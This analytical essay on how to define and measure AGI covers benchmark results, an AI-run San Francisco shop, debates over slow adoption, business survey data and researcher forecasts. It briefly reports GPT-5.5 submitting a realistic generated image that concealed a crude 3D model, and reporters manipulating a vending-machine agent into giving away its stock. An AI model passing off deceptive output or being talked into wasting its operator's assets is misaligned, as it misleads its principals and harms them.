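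But an AI checker may miss the same things as an AI worker. The center also built an automated judge, which approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges approved only 6.25%. Even if the automated judge approved every project the humans did, about two thirds of its approvals were mistakes. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a realistic picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this.

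The assumption of independence also matters, because errors may cluster in particular jobs. An agent that misreads one brief may get every step of that job wrong, then get every step of the next job right. In the extreme case, all its errors fall in the same 5% of jobs, and it completes the other 95%. Clustering therefore makes the first attempt more likely to succeed but makes retrying less useful. If errors were independent, three attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 36% to 74%, provided somebody could recognise the successful one. Retrying would not help an agent that misreads the brief the same way every time.

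The number of steps in a task also depends on which model does it. On GDPval tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The hours a task takes a human are therefore a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake, which may be one reason longer freelance projects weren't harder for AI.

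### An AI agent in charge of a shop

When an agent runs a real shop, mistakes such as ordering too much stock lose money, whereas in a test it can discard a bad attempt with little consequence. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, began by working with Anthropic on a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, which consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal later got the AI running a vending machine in the same project to give away its entire stock.

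In 2026 Andon Labs tested an AI agent called Luna in a real shop, Andon Market. The company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna internet access and a company credit card. According to SFist (2026), Luna had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, although the founders didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Luna found painters on the review site Yelp and sent them an inquiry. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff.

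Luna got the shop ready for opening day but scheduled no one to work. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported large, unnecessary orders in the first two weeks and Luna's prediction that the shop would be profitable within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) passed on a local reporter's findings under a headline that included "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reported that the staff were content.

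Luna's clearest failure involved an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look the policy up. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Luna could apply the policy once someone pointed to it but didn't notice by itself that it applied, and noticing such problems is a large part of a manager's job. A test that begins with a written brief would not have revealed this weakness.

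People therefore did much of the work. They provided the money, signed the lease, painted the walls, served in the shop and supervised the manager. Andon Market was never a business with "no human input", which is how Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise of the earlier machine.

The shop's losses are weaker evidence about AI than the forgotten policy. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs had no human-managed shop with the same budget, street and lease for comparison. Luna also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model by the summer. Still, although Luna had the job from the first day, it did not meet a deployment definition of AGI, because its employers had to remind it how to do the work.

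### From passing a test to getting hired

The Economic Turing Test requires an employer to hire an agent. Nobody hired GPT-5.5 for the freelance projects, and Luna's employers were running an experiment on it. An ordinary employer would have to consider several things that the tests leave out.

One is the time it takes to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional needs 404 minutes for an average GDPval task, while GPT-5 needs about four and a half. This makes GPT-5 look 90 times as fast. But an expert takes 109 minutes to check the result, and must do the task again if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that this would happen 61% of the time, since GPT-5's win rate was 39%:

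4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 would then make the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would be better off working alone. Even a perfect model could make the process only about 3.6 times as fast if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. The estimate somewhat understates the benefit of AI, because checking gets quicker with practice and employers check human work too. But it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic failures, which an employer who skipped the checks would eventually encounter. Experts put about 3% of GPT-5's failures in this category, which includes a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

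Liability and permission matter even when the work is good. If a freelancer's floor plan has the wrong measurements, the client can refuse to pay or demand compensation. An agent has no money or licence to lose, so a person or company must take responsibility for its work. Some employers may also need a licensed professional to sign the result. An agent can pass a test of drawing floor plans even if nobody has agreed to take responsibility for its plans or sign them.

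Both tests also leave out most work that involves other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that requires contact with a client or a team, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that an agent could score 100% and still be worse than people at such work. GDPval includes social workers, but only tasks such as writing a report, not visiting a family. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, concludes that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions.

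Epoch AI later tried to include more of this context by testing AI on its own employees' regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. The agents had to gather information and use tools as the staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. This doesn't mean they completed 65% of the tasks, because a research plan that meets most of its requirements may still be useless if it lacks a budget.

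Physical work needs a separate assessment. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. A definition of AGI based on capability could use the three-quarters figure, but an employer would care about the 0.3%. Tests of office work are also far from complete. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have at least one task covered by five or more questions in its collection of AI tests.

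Finally, an agent can only do paid work that someone wants. Clients had already paid for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but they may order different things once AI is available. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. An agent could therefore become able to complete all 240 projects in the index when clients no longer want that kind of work. Andon Market, by contrast, had an agent ready to sell things from the start, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them.

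## The dispute over whether slow adoption shows missing ability

In the accounting example, four people dated AGI to years 0, 2, 6 and 9. If most firms would adopt a system as able as an accountant within months, the four dates would nearly coincide, and it would hardly matter whether AGI meant ability or use. Someone who expects able systems to spread almost at once can also treat today's limited use of AI as evidence that it isn't able enough yet, but limited use is weak evidence for someone who expects adoption to take decades.

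### Patel's comparison with hiring

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives for his podcast, expects a short delay between ability and adoption. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that AI sees limited use outside programming because the models can't do the work. He calls the common explanation, that technology takes a long time to spread through firms and households, "cope", meaning a comforting excuse.

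Patel compares AI with a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad hire is expensive. AI as able as a person would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and learn what its other copies had learned, and an employer could order more copies of one that had already done well. Firms would therefore adopt such AI faster than they hire people, Patel argues. Patel also cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy almost immediately, and that AGI could do whatever they do.

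Patel expects firms to pay trillions of dollars a year for AI at this level, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He said the AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low.

He thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks like this. Training a model for each task would cost more than it saved, while a person can learn them from a few remarks.

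Patel defines AGI as something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. This is a capability definition, and he uses revenue only as evidence of that capability. He admits that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He now thinks his old idea of AGI was too narrow, because the revenue he expected did not follow. It is reasonable to learn from a mistake this way, but a definition that becomes stricter whenever revenue is lower than expected starts to work like an impact definition.

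The hiring comparison also leaves out how much existing institutions help human employees. Firms already have contracts, payrolls, references and employment law for people, and have had to invent the equivalents for AI. Many immigrants who have the skills for a job still wait years for a visa or a licence. Patel could answer that firms would quickly set up what they need for AI if they could save trillions, which seems more plausible for a marketing department than for a hospital.

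Patel also notes that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so anyone who compares AI with the median person will overestimate what it can earn. This limits the argument further, because low revenue is good evidence that AI does not match top professionals but weaker evidence that it does not match the median person, which is all that some definitions of AGI require.

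### Amodei's "fast, but not instant"

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. Amodei describes two exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, but not infinitely fast.

Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which a developer can set up very easily. At a large company, lawyers have to approve it, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Executives must justify spending perhaps $50 million, then work out how 3,000 developers will start using it. Startups therefore adopt it many months before a large food company does. Both kinds of firm can buy the same model on the same day, so the gap can't be due to a difference in the model's ability. That makes the example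 good evidence for Amodei's view, though only for a delay of months rather than decades.

Amodei also conceded to Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI", and said that everyone in Washington would know if a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed. He named the models' unreliable use of computer screens, a gap in ability, as one of the things "actually blocking deployment". The remaining disagreement is about timing. Amodei thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could come one or two years after models have the necessary ability. He allows that it could take five years, but doubts it.

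Amodei's spending at Anthropic fits this view. The company must order computing power a year or two before it can use it. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year, a rate that could in theory take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy, so he bought less. A large spending decision is better evidence of what someone believes than an interview, though a chief executive who privately doubted the models would also have been cautious.

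### Kapoor and Narayanan's decades

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a much longer delay. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI will take decades to spread, as electricity, computing and the internet did. Firms need useful products, trained staff and new ways of organising work, and governments need to adapt laws. An announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. People could judge only in retrospect whether a system had been AGI.

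They would reject the comparison with hiring, since they are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents can be "drop-in replacements" for workers. In medical research, for example, they say society shouldn't and won't let AI run large experiments on people by itself, so AI can't do a researcher's whole job, however able it is. They also expect workers to move to tasks that AI hasn't automated, so the work AI has to master keeps changing.

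Much of the dispute is about whether advanced AI will resemble a worker, who fits into an organisation designed for workers, or a machine, which often requires people to redesign the organisation. Patel mostly agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that current AI is closer to a machine. Kapoor and Narayanan don't attribute its slow spread to institutions alone. A Carnegie Endowment chart of the debate about AI and jobs places them among "the patient", who cite brittleness and poor learning from context as well as friction inside organisations.

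Slow adoption can be a cause of missing ability as well as a result of it. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that developers of systems such as self-driving cars have to let them fail in real conditions and learn from the failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

### How much slow adoption can prove

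The disagreement can be expressed as a single probability. Let *q* be the chance that we would see limited use even if AI were as able as human workers. If AI is not that able, limited use is practically certain. Someone who starts with even odds should then conclude:

chance that AI is able, given limited use = *q* / (1 + *q*)

The values below are illustrations of the three views, since none of these people has given such a number.

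| View | *q* | Chance that AI is able |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, one year after AI becomes able | 0.05 | 5% |
| Amodei, one year after | 0.60 | 38% |
| Amodei, six years after | 0.05 | 5% |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, six years after | 0.95 | 49% |

Patel treats limited use as nearly decisive evidence that a system lacks the ability, while Kapoor and Narayanan think it barely changes the odds. Amodei agrees with Patel only once a system has existed for a few years. The Census Bureau collected the adoption figures below when GPT-6 Astra had been out for only about a month, too soon for the figures to settle Brockman's claim about it.

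Patel and Amodei agree that AGI did not exist when they spoke, so adoption statistics from that time can't show how quickly it would spread. The statistics are more useful as evidence against the claim that AGI had already existed for years, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made in 2023. But they are evidence against it only if AGI is defined as AI that can match human workers.

### Growth as the test

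Impact definitions avoid the question of hidden ability because they count only effects that have already occurred. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI also depends partly on ability, although its short form suggests otherwise. Besides the comparison with past revolutions, Karnofsky listed more specific developments that would qualify. One is AI *capable* of doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of a person. This specifies the unit and base year, which OpenAI's charter leaves open. It also assumes that such ability would probably cause major economic change, an inference that Kapoor and Narayanan dispute.

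Microsoft's Satya Nadella proposed a stricter test in an interview with Patel in February 2025. He dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at about 10% a year. Microsoft had an interest in this view because of the AGI clause in its contract with OpenAI. Nadella may not have meant the growth benchmark as a definition of AGI. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a forum post about a later interview with Patel, concludes that he rejects the whole idea.

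The difference between 10% growth and ordinary growth is enormous. The time in which output doubles is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the annual growth rate:

- At 3%, output doubles in about 23 years.
- At 10%, it doubles in about 7 years.

By the time the slower economy had doubled, the faster one would be about nine times its original size.

The Industrial Revolution would have failed Nadella's test of 10% growth. *AGI is not a milestone* puts its average annual growth below 3%, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it was remarkable because that growth lasted for decades. AI could therefore be transformative in Karnofsky's sense without ever producing 10% growth. Growth at that rate doesn't prove that AGI exists either, since China's economy grew about 10% a year for roughly three decades without it.

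Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the weakest sector to hold back the rest. Suppose AI did half the work in every product instantly, while people did the other half no faster than before. Output per hour of human work could at most double, the equivalent of about seven years of 10% growth. After that, growth would depend on the half that AI couldn't do.

A forecaster can therefore expect the ability well before its effects. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, one researcher expects very fast growth in about 20 years, but expects capabilities sufficient for it in 10 to 15 years or sooner.

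### Forty years of electric motors

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of slow diffusion in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity, and David showed that electric power had also been slow to raise it. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* puts the delay at nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station and describes dynamos in that period as "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

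In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Cutover's *AI adoption* describes how owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This changed little about how the factory worked. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, and owners could then build on a single floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. Electricity didn't supply 75% of manufacturing power until 1929, nearly half a century after Edison's station opened.

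Kapoor and Narayanan would have predicted this pattern, since the benefits depended on redesigning the factory. Patel's argument doesn't apply to this case, because AI as able as people could plan a new building and teach people to use it, while a motor can do neither. But one of David's main explanations for the delay was that owners kept factories that still worked, and AI could not make an owner scrap one. Purely digital work requires less physical rebuilding, so the comparison probably exaggerates the delay for that work.

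Electricity also became cheaper during those decades. The technology that transformed factories in the 1920s was therefore better than the one owners had hesitated to buy in the 1890s, so the delay wasn't purely a result of slow diffusion.

### What firms report

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%, so the old and new results are not comparable. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) uses the official data to show that AI use, as measured by the new question, rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

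The next results may not be comparable either. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, starting 19 October. Under the new wording, a business that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as using Super Intelligence.

Other sources give much higher figures. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but that figure covers only businesses in data from the payments company Ramp. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census, Ramp and McKinsey estimates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

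| Who provides the data | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of US employers (Census Bureau) | Any use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| More than 85,000 US businesses (Ramp) | Payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9% |
| Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69% |
| 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue (McKinsey) | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

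None of these measures shows whether AI is doing a job. A firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI to automate its whole accounts department or to draft one email. The few figures on how much firms use AI suggest that most use is light. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data from the winter of 2025–26, finds that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

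The share of firms that use AI is consistent with all three views. Patel would expect wide but shallow use because he thinks the models can help with parts of a job but not take it over. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect it too, because they think firms add a new tool to their old routines before redesigning them. Amodei can point to how quickly adoption is rising.

Comparing firms' plans with their actual use of AI is slightly more helpful. A U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, covered by TechInformed, did this with the Census survey. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. If legal or security problems had been holding firms up unexpectedly, use should have fallen short of their plans. But the firms may have allowed for such delays, and the comparison doesn't explain why the other firms had no plans to use AI.

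### Jobs and productivity

Firms report that AI has had almost no effect on jobs. In the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% said it had made no difference, according to Tabarrok. The results were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

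Averages can hide effects on particular groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds signs that AI is affecting the youngest workers most in the occupations most exposed to it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that these occupations also differ in other ways, including how much employers over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work remotely.

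The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output rose while hours worked stayed the same, as one would expect if AI were doing more of the work. But quarterly figures vary widely, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has averaged 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

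An AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point would be hard to find in such data. The bureau first estimated 2.1% for the year, so a single revision moved the figure by more than the difference between the current cycle and the average since 1947. The current cycle also began three years before ChatGPT.

Patel would expect weak effects on jobs and productivity because he thinks the models are still missing something, while Kapoor and Narayanan would expect weak effects at this stage however capable the models were. Productivity can even fall at first while firms reorganise. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI productivity and uptake in firms* (2026) describes a study that found a "J-curve", a decline followed by gains, after firms deployed AI. If firms that adopted AI early pull ahead over the next few years without switching to better models, the need to reorganise was probably part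 of the reason for the weak early effects.

The figures do rule out some stronger claims. Total output in American business outside farming has grown by 2.7% a year since 2019, a rate at which it doubles in about 26 years. That is far too slow to meet Nadella's test for AGI.

### Revenue and programming

AI companies' own figures show a much faster change. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He treats this growth as the second of his two curves, the spread of AI through the economy. But the models improved greatly over the same years, so customers may have bought more because the product could do more. Even $10 billion is only about 1/5,000 of the $50 trillion that Patel gives for the world's wages.

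AI use grew fastest in programming. Amodei told the podcast Cheeky Pint that this was partly because the models are good at it, but was also "a statement about societal diffusion". Developers like new tools and can often install them without asking many people. Patel instead argues that code and its documentation contain most of what a newcomer needs to know, so a model can read them rather than spend six months learning on the job. Few other jobs leave such a complete written record. Programming has low barriers to adoption and also suits the models' abilities, so its early growth fits both explanations.

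Missing ability and barriers to adoption predict different outcomes for some jobs. AI models are well suited to programming, but a cautious bank has high barriers to adopting them. A small podcast could easily adopt AI for video editing, but an editor needs months to learn the host's taste. If AI takes over the bank's programming first, ability was probably the main obstacle. If it takes over the podcast's editing first, the obstacle was more likely procurement and habit.

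### Firms with few barriers

Patel told Amodei that he had spent years building AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" and he couldn't teach them to improve, so he still hired people. He had no legal department to convince and had good reason to want the tools to work. Epoch AI was also willing to automate its employees' tasks, but the best agents still fell short. Both cases suggest that the AI lacked the necessary ability, although two small organisations with high standards aren't a representative sample.

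AI companies provide a larger test, because they have the newest models before anyone else and their staff know how to use them. If barriers are the main problem, these companies should replace whole staff functions years before an insurance company does. Amodei said in February that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code, but he estimated that AI models made the company's work only 15–20% faster overall. At 20%, a staff of 100 does the work of 120, which is valuable but far from replacing them. Ability was therefore still a serious limit in February, even where barriers were lowest. Amodei estimated that the speed-up had been about 5% six months earlier, so the February figure is probably well out of date.

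The number of employees is a poor measure for this test. Amodei expects engineers to move to higher-level work even after AI can do all of today's engineering tasks, and a growing company may keep hiring. A better measure would be whether people still perform a particular function, such as testing software or answering customers.

Competition from new firms could also help settle the dispute. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) responds to a note from Citadel Securities, which argued that slow institutions will prevent AI from quickly displacing workers. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new firms drive out old ones. An established accounting firm may protect its routines for years, but that won't help if a new firm with ten people and good AI can do the work of a hundred for half the price.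 If such firms were legal and clients trusted them, but none succeeded, missing ability would be the best explanation. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, though that is far from running a firm on it.

The Census figures seem to contradict Amodei's claim that small firms move first, but large firms have more chances to count as users. According to Willison, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. If every department had an independent 10% chance of using AI, a firm with one department would have a 10% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). Health care is also above average at 27.6% despite heavy regulation, but most of the rules about treating patients don't apply when a clinic uses AI to write letters.

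A cleaner test would follow companies that have already dealt with barriers such as contracts, security reviews and staff training, because they can usually switch to a better model within days. If a company then hands over much more work, the old model's ability was holding it back. If it keeps giving the new model the same small tasks for a year, the problem is more likely to be how the company is organised. AI companies could already check this in their customers' usage records.

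## The survey of AI researchers and its two dates, 2047 and 2116

In an October 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take decades to spread, and factories took four decades to benefit from electric power. The much longer gap of 69 years between the survey's two dates doesn't measure this kind of delay, because both questions were about what machines would be able to do, not when they would be used.

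### Who answered, and what the dates are

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the survey and published the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025. They contacted people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Respondents got $50 each, and the invitation described the topic only vaguely so that it would not attract people with strong views. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to take part. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI of this kind would arrive.

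To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of questions. The question about tasks got 1,714 usable answers and the one about occupations 774. About half of each group said how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest gave the chance that the milestone would be reached within 10, 20, and 40 or 50 years.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The years 2047 and 2116 are where the average curves reach 50%, so they are not the answers of a typical researcher. If three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 90% for some year, the average is 35%, although the middle person said 10%. This matters most for 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that respondents' forecasts about occupations for 2100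 split into two large groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so probably few respondents put the chance for 2116 near 50%.

### "Think feasibility, not adoption"

The question about tasks concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other question concerned "full automation of labor", which happens when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

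| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 |

The survey's definitions for both dates include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The definition of full automation of labor also specifies that machines "could be built" for any occupation, which doesn't require anybody to build them. If machines became able to do every job in 2047 but employers refused to use them until 2116, the right answer to both questions would be 2047. The 69-year gap therefore does not measure the time from capability to deployment. Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND report separates capability, deployment and transformation, are wrong to write that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

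The mistake is easy to make because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a web page from the project that ran the survey, gives the definition of full automation without the instruction. The questionnaire included the instruction in its definition of a single automatable occupation, and respondents estimated dates for several occupations before they came to full automation. Some may have forgotten the instruction by then and thought about adoption, but we can't tell how many from their answers.

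Elsewhere in their report, Sarma and colleagues more plausibly attribute the gap to wording. There, however, they use an older survey's definition of HLMI, the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A long gap between most professions and all of them would be reasonable, but Grace and colleagues asked about every task.

Cost doesn't explain the gap either, because both definitions include the same cost condition. Neither is purely about skill, since a robot surgeon that operated perfectly at ten times a human surgeon's price would fail both.

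### Other explanations for the gap

An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, every occupation should be automatable too. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. Because they assigned the questions at random, it is unlikely that more cautious people happened to get the one about occupations. The curve-fitting is not responsible either, since the gap is just as obvious in the median raw answers that Adamczewski reports:

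| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |

One possibility is that "task" and "occupation" bring different things to mind. "Task" may suggest folding laundry or writing a short program, both among the survey's 39 tasks, while "occupation" suggests everything a surgeon or manager is responsible for over a career. Someone who thinks a job is more than the sum of its tasks could consistently give a later date for occupations. However, deciding what to do next and noticing that something has gone wrong are also tasks, and HLMI covers all tasks.

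The order of the questions may also have mattered. People who were asked about occupations began by estimating when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name a job they expected to be among the last automated, and estimate a date for that too. The most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work, which includes AI research. They therefore had a very hard case in mind when they reached the question about full automation. People asked about HLMI did not do this exercise. Researchers could measure its effect by giving it to half of the people asked about HLMI.

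Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those asked about occupations could allow for wars or bans on research. But the median chance within 20 years falls from 30% on the HLMI question to 2% on the occupations question. For disruption alone to explain that drop, respondents would have to think disruption about 93% likely (0.30 × 0.07 ≈ 0.02).

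Finally, many respondents may not have had settled opinions. Even with the same definition of HLMI, those asked to name a year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by fixed years put it 34 years away. The combined forecasts also had HLMI arriving before machines could replace surgeons and AI researchers or solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, which is impossible if HLMI includes every task. Different people answered many of these questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves.

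A mixture of these explanations seems most likely. The word "occupation" and the search for the hardest job probably both push uncertain people towards later dates. Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and combines the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. The reason for combining them is selective citation. Of seven academic articles that cited the survey's dates, six gave only the date for HLMI and none gave only the later one. A combined figure makes this selection harder, but it also hides the disagreement that makes the survey interesting. It would be better to report both dates with the wording of each question.

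### Beliefs from 2023

Both dates are based on forecasts that researchers made in October 2023. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it may have moved again since. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The journal article published in October 2025 covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

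More recent experience suggests that such forecasts give dates that are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had done worse. These results don't test a forecast for 2047, but they are a reason not to treat the researchers' dates as cautious lower limits.

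### A panel that asks about use and effects

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Some of the questions are about events that Grace and colleagues told their respondents to ignore.

One question is what percentage of American work hours generative AI will assist. Before November 2025, experts expected 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. The figure measures adoption, so a highly capable model that nobody used would leave it at zero. But AI can assist with an hour's work without being able to do the job, so even a high figure would not show that AGI existed.

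Panelists also rate how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round of the survey, from April and May 2026. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and 35% to higher levels. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

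In the same round, panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

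An unreleased model cannot qualify under this definition, however able it is. But this is not quite a deployment definition, since a company could offer a system for sale and find no buyers. In the accounting example, the system could not count before year 2, when it went on sale, and even then more than half of the panel would have to recognise it.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming that it did, expected it by 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and an even chance some years later. A footnote in the institute's article defines AGI as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work, a different standard from the 90th percentile.

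LEAP's earlier results had a similar problem. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert's answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and also certain that progress would not be rapid. An update to *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after critics objected.

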